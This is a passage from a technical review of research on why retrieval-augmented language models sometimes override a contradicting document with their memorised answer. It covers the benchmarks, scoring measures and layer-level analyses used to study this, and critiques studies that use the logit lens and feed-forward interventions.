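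| Source dataset | Questions | Stable memory answer | Memory answer conflicts with document |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| HotpotQA | 5,901 | 2,973 (50%) | 1,427 (24%) |
| NewsQA | 4,212 | 1,260 (30%) | 886 (21%) |
| Natural Questions | 7,314 | 4,419 (60%) | 1,409 (19%) |
| SearchQA | 16,980 | 12,133 (71%) | 1,441 (8%) |
| SQuAD | 10,490 | 5,024 (48%) | 2,225 (21%) |
| TriviaQA | 7,785 | 6,654 (85%) | 767 (10%) |

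(*ParamMute* also gives 572 conflicts for Natural Questions in its main text. The appendix figure of 1,409 is the one that adds up with the other counts.)

Huang and colleagues call an example "unfaithful" when judges find that the answer the model gave before it saw any document conflicts with the passage. The model may well still give the right answer once it has the passage.

Swaps also differ from natural conflicts in that they usually contradict something the model has right, while the conflicts in CoFaithfulQA all involve facts it has wrong. Models may be less likely to replace a remembered answer when it is correct. In one of the 2026 tests described below, Llama 4 Maverick adopted the document's answer for 83% of the questions it had answered incorrectly without a document, but only 57% of those it had answered correctly. The other four models showed no significant difference.

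### Why hallucination labels don't identify overrides

Two other datasets, RAGTruth and Dolly (AC), appear often in this literature. *ReDeEP* (Sun, Zang and colleagues, 2024) used both to study why models depart from accurate documents. In RAGTruth, people marked the hallucinations in responses that answer questions, summarise news or turn data into text. Dolly (AC), where AC stands for accurate context, covers summaries, questions about a supplied text and information extraction.

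A hallucination label in these datasets means the response contains something the document contradicts or doesn't support, so it covers misreadings and inventions as well as overrides. Sun and colleagues separate hallucination from knowledge conflict because a conflict can lead to a hallucination but often doesn't.

An override requires a conflict between the model's memory and the document, and a response that matches the memory answer. A conflict label covers only the first condition, because it describes the question regardless of how the model answers. A hallucination label describes the response but not its cause, so a layer that is more active during hallucinations in RAGTruth may be involved in overrides, but it could equally be involved in misreading or invention. A researcher could recover some overrides from the question-answering part of RAGTruth by asking the same model each question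 without its document and checking whether it gives the same hallucinated answer. This would be much harder for summaries, where there's often no question to ask without the article.

### Scoring the answers

Most studies of overrides report some version of three numbers. Context recall (ConR) is the percentage of conflict questions on which the response gives the context answer. Memory recall (MemR) is the percentage on which it gives the memory answer. The memorisation ratio (MR), which Longpre and colleagues introduced, compares the two:

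$$\mathrm{MR} = \frac{\mathrm{MemR}}{\mathrm{MemR} + \mathrm{ConR}}$$

On the HotpotQA conflicts in CoFaithfulQA, Huang and colleagues measured a MemR of 13.88% and a ConR of 60.34% for unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct. The ratio is

$$\frac{13.88}{13.88 + 60.34} = \frac{13.88}{74.22} \approx 18.7\%$$

Overrides made up 13.88% of all responses here. The 18.7% ratio is higher because it leaves out responses that gave neither answer. If no response gave both answers, those that gave neither made up 25.78%, more than the overrides. Only 24% of the HotpotQA questions had a stable memory answer that conflicted with the document, so these overrides amount to about 3% of the full set.

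The ratio can be misleading because it ignores responses that give neither the context answer nor the original answer. On the ConFiQA set in which every step is false, Bi and colleagues found that GPT-4o gave the context answer 1.6% of the time and the original answer 30.3% of the time. The ratio is about 95%, although most responses gave neither answer. The ratio can also hide a fall in ConR. On HotpotQA, a prompt that presented the document as someone's opinion and told Llama to follow it cut MemR from 13.88% to 10.72%, but it also cut ConR from 60.34% to 47.79%, so the ratio barely changed.

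A low ratio is ambiguous if nobody has checked the memory answers. As *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) points out, the model may never have known the original answer. For example, one of Longpre and colleagues' models had a ratio of 29.5% on questions it had trained on, but only 1.5% on new questions whose answers never appeared in the training data.

A simple search for the document's answer would credit the document with a response such as "The passage says 1980, but the scheme began in 1979", which contains both years. Bi and colleagues therefore don't count a response as following the context if it negates the context answer or also gives the original one. Requiring an exact match, however, can miss responses that do follow the context. Llama 2 7B gave the context answer to 61.5% of ConFiQA's single-fact questions by Bi and colleagues' main measure, but to 0.5%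 by exact match, because it answered in sentences.

Some studies skip generation and compare the probabilities that the model assigns to the two answers. This avoids errors in matching generated text to an answer and suits work with logits, but it counts the model as favoring one of the two answers even when it would have generated something else.

### How often current models override a document

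Recent models usually follow a document that contradicts their stored knowledge, at least in simple tests. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) tested five models on 450 questions from PopQA, a dataset of facts about subjects that range from obscure to famous. The "document" was a single false sentence, such as one naming the wrong director for a film. The table gives the percentage of answers that followed the false sentence under three kinds of prompt.

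| Model | Sentence and question only | Model has already stated its own answer | Model told to use its own knowledge |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99% | 85% | 8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 98% | 84% | 6% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98% | 96% | 12% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 96% | 53% | 71% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 85% | 73% | 51% |

The last column comes from a subset of 100 questions. When the prompt for that subset included an instruction to rely only on the document, all five models did so every time.

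Some of the answers that didn't follow the sentence weren't overrides. About a quarter of DeepSeek's answers in the middle column gave neither candidate, so it kept its own answer in only about 21% of cases. The first column probably overstates how often models follow a document that contradicts something they firmly know. Without a document, the models answered only 40% to 62% of the questions correctly, and Jeripity Venkata asked each question once, without checking whether the answers were stable. Llama followed the sentence 72% of the time for well-known subjects, compared with 95% for obscure ones.

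Retrieved passages are longer and messier than a single assertion. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) found that Qwen3-8B assigned a higher probability to the context answer in 88% of 400 NQ-Swap cases and favoured memory in the other 12%. On ConflictQA, another set of contradictory passages, it favoured memory in 2%. Using real documents, *Time Present and Time Past* reports that the model still answered 29.2% of questions incorrectly when it had the correct document. Some of those failures may be overrides, but the benchmark doesn't separate them from misreadings.

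Rates are much higher on ConFiQA, where GPT-4o had a memorisation ratio of 82.5% on single-fact questions in late 2024. The tests are too different to show that models have since become far more likely to follow documents. *SPARK* (Li, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that unmodified Qwen3-8B matched the context answer on only 27.17% of the same kind of question, but it required an exact match, so some of the misses may have given the context answer in different words.

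The same model's override rate can vary widely between tests. Huang and colleagues ran unmodified Llama-3-8B-Instruct on both benchmarks and got memorisation ratios between 8% and 21% on the six parts of CoFaithfulQA, but 59% on ConFiQA's single-fact questions. The gap could come from the swapped text, the popularity of the subjects, or the fact that ConFiQA mostly contradicts things the model has right. An override rate therefore means little unless the type of conflict and the prompt are reported with it. *Task Matters* adds that the damage from a conflict depends on how much knowledge the task requires, so rates from question answering may not carry over to other uses.

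The number of passages also matters. *Rich Knowledge Sources Bring Complex Knowledge Conflicts* (2022) found memorisation ratios below 3.6% on Natural Questions and 8.5% on TriviaQA in an older system trained with many passages per question. A test with a single passage may overstate how often memory overrides the text in a system that retrieves dozens of good passages.

Research on the mechanism uses a narrower range of models than these measurements do, because it requires access to weights and internal states, which rules out GPT-5.5 and Claude. Most studies choose open models of 1 to 13 billion parameters because running them repeatedly takes little compute. Sun and colleagues used Llama models of 7, 8 and 13 billion, and *SPARK* uses Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 8 billion. Huang and colleagues worked mainly with an 8-billion-parameter Llama but checked one finding on models of 32 and 70 billion.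 Size may well matter, since the memorisation ratio on familiar questions rose from under 15% to at least 50% when Longpre and colleagues increased their models from 60 million to 11 billion parameters.

Overrides can also be scarce in the models whose internals researchers study. At the rates above, the 1,427 HotpotQA conflicts would include about 200 in which Llama-3-8B-Instruct overrode the document and about 860 in which it followed the document. Comparing these two groups is more informative than comparing conflicts with non-conflicts, because in both groups the model had a stored answer that the document contradicted.

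## Finding the layer at which the answer changes

After collecting questions on which the model overrides the retrieved document, a researcher can use the logit lens to track the rank of the document's answer from layer to layer.

Ma and colleagues tracked the correct answer's rank across layers for 500 questions with knowledge conflicts, sampled from the Natural Questions training set. In 282 of them (56%), the correct answer ranked first at some layer but was not the model's final answer. In 154 of these cases, it ranked first in the intermediate layers but not in later ones, and in the other 128 it stayed first until the last layer. They call this pattern parametric suppression.

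A vocabulary contains tens of thousands of tokens, so the correct one is unlikely to rank first by chance. In most of the 282 cases, attention had probably brought the document's answer to the right position, and something went wrong later. The other 218 cases are less clear, because Ma and colleagues call their sample both conflict cases and error cases. If the model answered all 500 questions incorrectly, the correct answer never ranked first in those 218, and in some of them the model may have failed to bring in the evidence at all.

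### Why a lost lead may not be an override

Token rankings also change across layers when no document contradicts what the model learned in training. *interpreting GPT* (2020), a post by the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist, introduced the logit lens and applied it to GPT-2 with the abstract of the GPT-3 paper as input. After "model with 175", the top token was at first "million" and, in later layers, a comma, while the real text continues with "billion".

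In another example from the post, GPT-2 processed a text that used the phrase "when people say plasma" and later began to repeat it. The model correctly predicted "plasma" the second time, but the word ranked low until the last few layers. A late change in the top-ranked word can therefore be a normal part of copying from the prompt.

Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of the changes they counted may be legitimate reasoning steps. They don't report the comparison group needed to estimate how many. Conflict questions on which the same model followed the document would be a natural choice. If, on about half of those questions, the memory answer ranked first at some layer before losing to the document's answer, the 56% would show only that the two answers often switch ranks.

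The count also tracks only the correct answer, so it doesn't establish that the memory answer was what replaced it. In the paper's main example, the question is how many episodes there are in season 5 of *The Curse of Oak Island*. The correct answer according to the dataset, 111, leads in the intermediate layers, but the model outputs 5. Since the question itself contains a 5, the model may have copied it rather than recalled it. (A season of 111 episodes is also implausible, so the dataset may be wrong.)

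Finally, a reading taken after a whole layer doesn't separate its attention write from its feed-forward write. Ma and colleagues put forward the feed-forward layers as a hypothesis, based on earlier work that treats those layers as stores of facts. A researcher can separate the two by taking another reading between the writes. It also helps to track the margin instead of the rank, since a rank doesn't show how large a lead is. If $M(h)$ is the margin that the lens gives for a state $h$, the two writes in layer $l$ change it by

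$$\Delta^{\text{att}}_l = M(h_{l-1} + a_l) - M(h_{l-1}), \qquad \Delta^{\text{ff}}_l = M(h_l) - M(h_{l-1} + a_l)$$

These changes across all layers add up to the total change in the margin from the start of the model to the end. A negative change means the write moved the model away from the document's answer. In the invented example with logits of 2.0 for 1980 and 1.0 for 1979, the feed-forward change is −2.0.

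### How reliable the logit lens is

All of these readings assume that the model's final step can decode an intermediate state. The lens in effect sets every later write to zero. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) describes two ways this can go wrong. Later layers may add roughly the same vector on every prompt, so the lens leaves out a constant that the model relies on. The way the residual stream represents information can also drift from layer to layer.

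The errors can be large. For BLOOM and OPT-125M, two older models, the lens's top prediction was often the input token in more than half the layers. For GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21.

Belrose and colleagues also measured the lens's bias, which is how far its average probability for each token over a large body of text differs from the model's. They used KL divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical. The bias was 4 to 5 bits in most layers of GPT-Neo-2.7B, compared with 0.0068 bits between the final outputs of Pythia models with 160 million and 12 billion parameters.

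Bias of this kind could make an override appear where none occurred. Suppose the lens gives 1980 too much probability in the middle layers regardless of the prompt, perhaps because it is a round number. Then 1980 would seem to lose its lead late in the model whenever the final answer was 1979, even if no layer had suppressed it. Removing the document and reading the same layers again would test for this. If 1980 still ranks first, the document is not the reason for its lead.

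The 128 cases in which the correct answer lost only at the last layer are the most doubtful. Belrose and colleagues found that the statistics of the residual stream often change sharply at the final layer, so the lens may give wrong results for the states just before that layer. In some of those cases, the last layer may just have been converting the state into the form the output step needs.

Their alternative is the tuned lens, which passes the state through a learned translation before applying the logit lens:

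$$\mathrm{TunedLens}_l(h_l) = \mathrm{LogitLens}(A_l h_l + b_l)$$

Each layer has its own matrix $A_l$, which corrects for drift, and vector $b_l$, which stands in for the missing constant. *LLM Microscope* (2025), a study of answer correctness and the use of context, describes the translation as improving the magnitude and direction of the state. Belrose and colleagues trained the translations to match the model's final probabilities, without changing the model.

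The tuned lens had much less bias than the logit lens and predicted the next token better in every model family tested. The directions in the residual stream that most affected the lens's predictions also tended to affect the model's output more than other directions did. Translations trained on LLaMA 13B worked nearly as well on Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from it, so researchers may not need to train new ones for every variant of a model.

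The tuned lens, however, may show an override too early. It is trained to match the model's final output, which includes whatever the late layers add. If those layers regularly add the same memorised association, the lens may learn to predict it, and 1979 would then appear as the top answer before the layer that writes it has run. The logit lens more closely reflects what the layers have written so far. A change in the top answer that appears at a similar depth with both lenses is therefore better evidence than one that appears with only one of them.

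### Measuring feed-forward activity

Tracking an answer through the layers requires knowing the answer in advance. Some researchers instead measure how active each feed-forward layer is, assuming that more activity means more use of stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues each defined such a score. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026), a study of why models cite sources that don't support what they have written, defines another.

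| Score | Source | What it measures for one token |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parametric Knowledge Score | Sun and colleagues | How much the logit-lens probabilities change across the feed-forward layer |
| Activation ratio | Huang and colleagues | The share of the layer's neurons with a coefficient above zero |
| Parametric Force Score | Dassen and colleagues | The length of the feed-forward write, $\lVert u_l \rVert$ |

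The Parametric Knowledge Score compares two distributions over the vocabulary. If $p$ is the logit-lens distribution just before the feed-forward write and $q$ is the one just after it, the score is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between them:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p, q) = \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, m), \qquad m = \tfrac{1}{2}(p + q)$$

where $\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = \sum_i p_i \ln(p_i / m_i)$. In the invented example, with only two candidates, the probabilities of 1980 and 1979 go from (0.731, 0.269) to (0.269, 0.731). Their average $m$ is (0.5, 0.5), so

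$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, m) = 0.731 \ln\frac{0.731}{0.5} + 0.269 \ln\frac{0.269}{0.5} \approx 0.278 - 0.167 = 0.111$$

The second term has the same value, so the score is about 0.111 nats, the unit that goes with natural logarithms.

Suppose instead that 1979 is ahead before the layer, and the layer changes the answer to 1980. The probability of 1980 rises from 0.269 to 0.731, the probability of 1979 falls from 0.731 to 0.269, and the score is again 0.111. The score is therefore the same whether the layer overrides the document's answer or switches to it. It also rises when a layer changes the probability of a comma or a capital letter, and Sun and colleagues average it over every token in the response.

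The activation ratio doesn't depend on the lens, but it has the same limitation. It counts a neuron that raises the logit of 1980 the same as one that raises the logit of 1979, and a coefficient of 0.01 the same as one of 10. It also leaves out neurons with negative coefficients, although these contribute to the output in gated layers such as those in Llama 3.

The Parametric Force Score takes the size of a write into account, and Dassen and colleagues chose it partly because they consider the logit lens unreliable. But reversing a write's direction turns support for 1979 into suppression without changing the write's length. A long write may also have little effect on any logit if it mostly carries information for later layers.

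These scores help find layers that behave differently in two groups of responses. To tell whether a layer shifts the output away from the document's answer, a researcher still needs a signed measure, such as the change in the margin.

### Measuring how much the model uses the document

For attention, Sun and colleagues defined the External Context Score. They compute it for each attention head and each generated token as follows:

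1. Take the 10% of document tokens to which the head attends most.
2. Average those tokens' states after the last layer.
3. Compute the cosine similarity between that average and the generated token's own state after the last layer.

A high External Context Score means that the generated text resembles the part of the document that the head attended to. A low score has at least two possible causes: attention failed and the head attended to the wrong part, or the head attended to the right part and the information was lost in later layers. The generated token's final state includes the output of every feed-forward layer, so a late layer that replaced 1980 with 1979 could lower the scores of heads that had correctly found 1980.

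Dassen and colleagues criticise the score for including the whole prompt, instructions and all, although the formula in the original paper covers only the document. Their replacement, the Contextual Alignment Score, averages all the document tokens, weighted by the attention each receives. Like the original score, it compares final states, so it has the same problem. A separate score measures how much attention goes to the first token of the prompt, which they think helps the model combine information.

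They also introduced the Pathway Alignment Score, the cosine similarity between a layer's attention write and its feed-forward write. It is close to 1 when the two point in the same direction and close to −1 when the feed-forward layer cancels what attention added. Of these scores, this one comes closest to describing an override. But it compares writes only within the same layer, and it uses each entire write, not just the part that separates 1980 from 1979.

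### Which layers stand out

Sun and colleagues applied their two scores to Llama-2-7B-chat on RAGTruth, with the retrieved document in the prompt. The later feed-forward layers had higher Parametric Knowledge Scores on hallucinated responses than on truthful ones. The paper multiplies the differences by ten million to plot them, so they look tiny, but this may partly reflect how the researchers scaled the divergence. RAGTruth also labels misreadings and inventions as hallucinations, so the differences aren't specific to overrides.

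Another result casts doubt on whether the score measures the use of stored knowledge. Sun and colleagues looked at truthful responses where the model could also answer correctly without the document. Feed-forward scores were lower on these than on hallucinated responses, even though the model had the relevant knowledge. A likely reason is that the feed-forward layers have little left to change when stored knowledge matches the document. The score may then be higher wherever the model is uncertain, whatever the cause.

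Of the model's 1,024 attention heads, 1,006 had higher External Context Scores on truthful responses. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because every head's score uses the same final state of the generated token. If that state becomes less similar to the document for any reason, nearly all the scores will fall together. The heads with the largest differences tended to be those whose weights copy tokens, but the correlation was moderate, at 0.41.

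In a follow-up check on hallucinated responses, Sun and colleagues took the part of the document that received the most attention and had GPT-4o judge whether it contained the evidence that the response conflicted with. It did in 77.5% of cases, so the model usually seems to find the right passage and then lose the information. Sun and colleagues suggest that attention heads that suppress copying may be responsible, which would place at least part of the loss in attention rather than in the feed-forward layers.

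Huang and colleagues used CoFaithfulQA to map the activation ratio across the layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Most layers showed little difference between the examples they label faithful and unfaithful, but a narrow band of middle-to-deep layers was more active on the unfaithful ones. The pattern also appeared in Qwen-2.5-32B and Llama-3-70B. They report that the band typically lies between 60% and 85% of the model's depth, or roughly layers 19 to 27 in a 32-layer model.

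It's unclear whether this map concerns overrides. The labelled responses are the answers the model gave without a document, and Huang and colleagues don't say whether they added the document when they recorded the activations. If they didn't, the map shows where activity is higher when the model recalls something incorrect, and the activity could be higher just because the subject is less familiar. If they did add the document and then fed the model its earlier answer, the map shows where activity is higher while the model processes an answer that contradicts the document. This is closer to an override, but the model might not have given that answer if it had been shown the document.

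Neither map compares conflict questions on which the model overrode the document with those on which it followed the document, though that comparison would be more informative.

Dassen and colleagues found the opposite association. They prompted two Llama models, with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters, to write long reports from up to 15 documents, and examined the digit that identifies the source in each citation. In both models, feed-forward writes were longer for correct citations than for incorrect ones. The researchers suggest that the feed-forward layers were confirming what attention had brought in from the documents.

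This doesn't directly contradict the other two studies, because the tasks and scores differ. A model also can't have memorised in training which number a document has in the prompt, so a strong write at that digit is unlikely to be a recalled fact. But the result is good evidence that strong feed-forward activity alone isn't a sign of override.

The first three studies roughly agree on depth. Ma and colleagues point to deep layers, Sun and colleagues to later ones, and Huang and colleagues to a band that begins past the middle. This is not very surprising, since much of a model's answer takes shape at those depths whatever its source, as "French" did when Yao and colleagues studied recall without a document. A layer in this region could be active because it causes the override, or because it is responding to an outcome earlier layers have already determined. Telling these apart requires changing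 the layer's output, as both Sun and colleagues and Huang and colleagues later did.

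## Testing whether feed-forward layers cause the override

A feed-forward layer can be active during overrides without causing them. Suppose attention heads in the middle of the model have already put 1979, the memory answer, 3 logits ahead of 1980, and a later feed-forward layer adds another logit to whichever answer is leading. That layer would be active in every override of this kind, and its write would favour the memory answer. But removing the write would only shrink the lead from 4 logits to 3, and the model would still answer 1979.

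A causal test changes a layer's write and measures the effect on the answer. Researchers usually multiply the write by a number, where zero removes it and anything above one amplifies it. If the model answers 1980 once the write is removed, the override depended on that write. Amplifying the write is less informative. If a write much larger than normal changes a correct answer to 1979, the layer can produce an override, but its normal write may still be too small to do so.

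Almost any large change to a model makes its output worse, so these tests also need comparisons. Researchers can change other layers by the same amount, or they can measure the effect on both answers. General damage should tend to make both answers less probable, while removing the cause of an override should make 1980 more probable.

### Amplifying the suspected layers

Sun and colleagues took the five feed-forward layers whose Parametric Knowledge Scores correlated most strongly with hallucination and multiplied their outputs by ten. They then measured the negative log-likelihood of truthful responses from RAGTruth, a loss that rises as the model gives a fixed text a lower probability. A token with a probability of 0.5 contributes 0.69, and one with a probability of 0.1 contributes 2.30.

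As a control, the researchers amplified the feed-forward layers nearest to the suspected ones. Amplifying the suspected layers raised the loss on truthful responses significantly more than amplifying the control layers did. The control layers were at a similar depth, so the difference isn't just due to late layers being more sensitive than early ones.

The main problem is that the intervention multiplies the layers' outputs by ten, so the test can't establish that they cause hallucinations at their normal strength. A layer that normally lowers the margin by 0.1, which would rarely change an answer, would lower it by 1.0 after this intervention. The control also matches the layers' depth but not the size of their outputs. If the suspected layers normally write longer vectors than their neighbours, multiplying those vectors by ten disturbs the residual stream more, whatever they contain.

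Sun and colleagues also measured the loss only on truthful responses, so the experiment doesn't distinguish between amplified layers pushing the model towards its stored knowledge and amplified layers just damaging the model. In the first case, answers from memory should have become more probable, while in the second, the loss on hallucinated responses should have risen too. A parallel test of attention also gave a positive result. Replacing the attention scores of 32 copying heads with random noise raised the loss more than doing the same to other heads in the same layers.

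### Suppressing the suspected layers

Huang and colleagues ran the test in the opposite direction. They used unfaithful answers, which Llama-3-8B-Instruct had given from memory and which conflicted with the document. They took the feed-forward layers that were more active on these answers, multiplied the layers' outputs by six factors from 0 to 1.25, and measured the model's loss on the same answers. The loss rose steadily as the outputs shrank and was highest when the factor was 0.

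Their control was the unmodified model, which isn't sufficient. The model produced these answers itself, so it presumably gives them a fairly high probability to begin with, and almost any damage would lower it. Removing these layers does cause a lot of damage. In a version that Huang and colleagues later trained with the layers suppressed, accuracy on grade-school maths problems was 9.93% with full suppression and 63.70% with the layers switched back on. Removing a different group of layers might have raised the loss on unfaithful answers just as much. (They did compare other groups of layers, but only in models that they trained further.)

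The loss on faithful answers is a more useful comparison, because these answers also came from the model's memory but agree with the document. However, the paper reports in one passage that this loss fell as suppression increased, and in another that it rose mildly. A fall would be good evidence that suppression acts specifically on answers that contradict the document, while a mild rise would suggest some general damage, with a larger effect on the unfaithful answers.

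The most informative setting is probably 1.25, which makes the writes slightly stronger than normal. At this setting, the loss on unfaithful answers fell and the loss on faithful answers rose moderately. General damage doesn't easily explain the fall, and a general increase in the model's confidence in its own answers should have lowered both losses.

Because a higher loss on 1979 doesn't mean that the model now answers 1980, Huang and colleagues also measured its answers on CoFaithfulQA and ConFiQA, before any further training. Stronger suppression lowered both memory recall and the memorisation ratio. The ratio matters because memory recall could also be low if the model had stopped giving usable answers. These results are the most direct evidence from the two studies that the suspected layers contribute to overrides, although they again lack a comparison with other layers.

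### Scaling one layer at a time

Yang (2026), in *More Than Memory*, changed feed-forward layers individually. Using the notation from earlier, the intervention on layer $l$ is

$$h_l = h_{l-1} + a_l + \alpha\, u_l$$

where $u_l$ is the feed-forward write and $\alpha$ takes nine values from 0 to 2. At $\alpha = 1$ the model is unmodified. For each value, Yang measured the margin of the correct answer over the best incorrect token. The two extreme settings determine the layer's role:

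| Role | Margin when the write is removed | Margin when the write is doubled |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Suppressor | Rises | Falls |
| Amplifier | Falls | Rises |
| Calibrated | Falls | Falls |

A layer counts as weak or mixed if either change is smaller than 0.1. So do the few layers where removing the write and doubling it both raise the margin.

A "suppressor" here is any layer whose write lowers the margin, whether by lowering the correct answer's logit, raising a rival's, or both. The term therefore covers both feed-forward explanations for an override.

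Yang also calculated the slope of the margin at the layer's normal strength:

$$s_l = u_l \cdot \nabla M$$

Here $\nabla M$ is the gradient of the margin, a vector that gives the effect on the final margin of a small change to each number in the residual stream after layer $l$. The dot product with the write is positive if strengthening the write slightly would raise the margin, and negative if it would lower it. Extending this slope in a straight line gives a prediction for other strengths:

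$$M(\alpha) - M(1) \approx (\alpha - 1)\, s_l$$

In the invented example, the late feed-forward layer subtracts 0.6 from the logit of 1980 and adds 1.4 to the logit of 1979, so $s = -0.6 - 1.4 = -2.0$. Scaling its write gives these results:

| $\alpha$ | 1980 | 1979 | Margin |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | +1.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| 1 | 1.4 | 2.4 | −1.0 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 3.8 | −3.0 |

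The layer is a suppressor because removing its write raises the margin by 2.0 and doubling it lowers the margin by 2.0. The model answers 1980 whenever $\alpha$ is below 0.5. The straight-line prediction is exact here only because the example leaves out the final rescaling and any later layers, which can make the margin change nonlinearly with $\alpha$ in a real model.

### What Yang found

In the main tests, a model had to answer a question about a piece of information, the "needle", hidden in a context of about 8,000 tokens. In literal retrieval, the question shares words with the needle, while in semantic retrieval the overlap is minimal, so the model has to connect related ideas. For example, the needle might be that someone lives beside the Eiffel Tower, and the question might be who lives in Paris. To answer a question like this from the document, the model needs some stored knowledge,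 in this case that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris.

The table gives the number of layers in each role for the four models.

| Model | Retrieval | Suppressor | Amplifier | Calibrated | Weak or mixed | Final layer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pythia-1B | Literal | 5 | 2 | 2 | 7 | Suppressor |
| Pythia-1B | Semantic | 3 | 0 | 8 | 5 | Suppressor |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | Literal | 7 | 3 | 10 | 4 | Suppressor |
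| SmolLM2-1.7B | Semantic | 1 | 4 | 12 | 7 | Calibrated |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Literal | 4 | 4 | 18 | 2 | Suppressor |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Semantic | 4 | 3 | 14 | 7 | Suppressor |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Literal | 8 | 6 | 6 | 12 | Suppressor |
| Qwen3.5-9B | Semantic | 9 | 2 | 9 | 12 | Suppressor |

The final feed-forward layer was a suppressor in seven of the eight cases. The largest effect was in Qwen3.5-9B on literal retrieval, where removing the layer's write raised the margin by 3.49 and doubling it lowered the margin by 3.10. The smallest was in Qwen2.5-7B on semantic retrieval, where removing the write raised the margin by 0.17.

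Across all 200 layers, though, only 41 are suppressors. Another 79 are calibrated layers, where any large change in the size of the write makes retrieval worse. This is a good reason not to weaken feed-forward layers indiscriminately.

The effect of weakening feed-forward layers also depends on their depth. Yang divided each model into four blocks and reduced all the feed-forward writes in one block to a quarter of their normal size. In Pythia and the two Qwen models, weakening the first block lowered the margin by 2.80 to 11.26, while weakening the last block raised it by 0.46 to 3.47. In SmolLM2, weakening the last block helped literal retrieval but hurt semantic retrieval.

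Sixty of the 100 layers had different roles in literal and semantic retrieval (95% confidence interval 50% to 69%). Many of these layers probably moved into or out of the weak group. Some of the changes may also be noise, since about 11% of layers in the three main models changed role when Yang left out one of the three random seeds. By a stricter count, there were 20 layers where reducing the write to a quarter clearly helped one kind of retrieval and clearly hurt the other. In layer 15 of Qwen2.5-7B, for example, it hurt literal retrieval and helped semantic retrieval.

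Even 20% is evidence against the idea that certain feed-forward layers are simply where memory interferes with the document. A layer that a researcher identifies as harmful on one set of questions may be useful on another.

### How much the slope explains

The sign of $s$ almost always matched the layer's role. It was negative for 34 of 35 suppressors and positive for all 18 amplifiers. (These counts are lower than the table's because Yang calculated slopes for only some of SmolLM2's layers.) Among calibrated layers, it was positive for 27 of 61.

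Much of this match follows from how the roles are defined, although Yang presents it as an explanation of them. For a suppressor, the margin is higher than normal at $\alpha = 0$ and lower than normal at $\alpha = 2$, so it falls overall as $\alpha$ increases. The slope at $\alpha = 1$ can be positive only if the margin temporarily rises there. The result shows that this rarely happens, which wasn't guaranteed, but it doesn't explain why a layer's write points against the correct answer.

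The slope is still useful because it takes little compute to calculate. Measuring the full curves for Qwen2.5-7B required testing 252 combinations of layer and strength, while a single backward pass gives the slope at every layer for one question. However, the calculation requires knowing the correct answer, so researchers can use it to study overrides, but it can't by itself detect one in a deployed system.

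The slope predicts the direction of an effect better than its size. In literal retrieval, the straight-line formula accounted for 60% to 89% of the variation in the effects of weakening a layer. In semantic retrieval, it accounted for 64% in Qwen3.5-9B but only 14% in Pythia and 7% in Qwen2.5-7B. Even there, it predicted the direction correctly about 80% of the time.

The length of a write did not help identify a layer's role. A classifier that used this length relative to the residual stream, trained on some models and tested on another, had a balanced accuracy of 20%, compared with 33% for guessing among the three roles. Adding the layer's depth as an input raised accuracy only to 32%. This is further evidence against treating strong feed-forward activity as a sign of override, which the Parametric Force Score might lead researchers to do.

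### Do these suppressors cause overrides?

Yang also tested the two Qwen models on 200 questions about real documents from LongBench, a collection of long-context tasks. For each model, Yang selected the three strongest suppressors on one set of questions, then halved their writes and measured the margin on a separate set. The margin rose by an average of 3.01. Halving the writes of random layers raised it by 0.13, and halving the writes of layers whose writes were about as long as the suppressors' lowered it by 0.14.

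These are the best controls in any of the feed-forward experiments described here. They rule out the possibility that any layers, or any layers with equally large writes, would have the same effect. The layers also kept their effect on questions that Yang hadn't used to choose them. But the gain is in the margin, which could rise by 3 without changing any answers if the correct answers were already ahead or too far behind.

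More importantly, the tests don't establish a conflict between a document and stored knowledge. The best incorrect token might be a distractor from the context, a common word or an answer from memory. On LongBench, the incorrect options were answers drawn from the same dataset. Yang didn't ask the models the questions without the documents, so we don't know which incorrect answers, if any, the models would have given from memory.

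Needles are often arbitrary facts that a model couldn't have learned in training. If the final layer lowers the margin on such questions, it can't be replacing the document's answer with a stored alternative about the same subject. Yang suggests that it adds support for common continuations, which then compete with the retrieved answer. Alternatively, the final layer might make the model less confident in general. It would then count as a suppressor on questions that the model gets right, because it would reduce the correct answer's lead. On an override, it might reduce the lead of 1979 and so move the model slightly towards 1980.

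The final layer's role also changed on LongBench. It remained a suppressor in Qwen2.5-7B, but in Qwen3.5-9B, removing its write raised the margin by 5.47 and doubling the write raised it by 1.25. Together, these two increases don't fit a simple account in which memory overpowers evidence.

Yang's method could test overrides directly with two changes. Each question would need a consistent answer from memory that contradicts the document, and the margin would need to compare that answer with the document's answer. If feed-forward layers cause the override, the suppressors should have a larger effect when the model overrides the document than when it follows it. Removing them should also change the answer more often than removing layers with equally large writes.

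### When feed-forward interventions do little

The clearest negative result comes from models that answer questions about images. In *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2025) showed LLaVA-NeXT-7B and Gemma3-12B pictures of implausible scenes. One showed a wolf howling at the sun, with the prompt "The wolf is howling at the". Without the picture, LLaVA-NeXT gave "moon" a probability of 78%. Adding the picture lowered that to 17% and made "sun" the most likely completion, at 26%.

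Ortu and colleagues first applied the logit lens to each block's output in about 430 examples per model. Attention blocks tended to favour the word that matched the picture, while feed-forward blocks more often favoured the word that matched stored knowledge, most strongly in the upper layers. We would expect this pattern if feed-forward layers cause the override.

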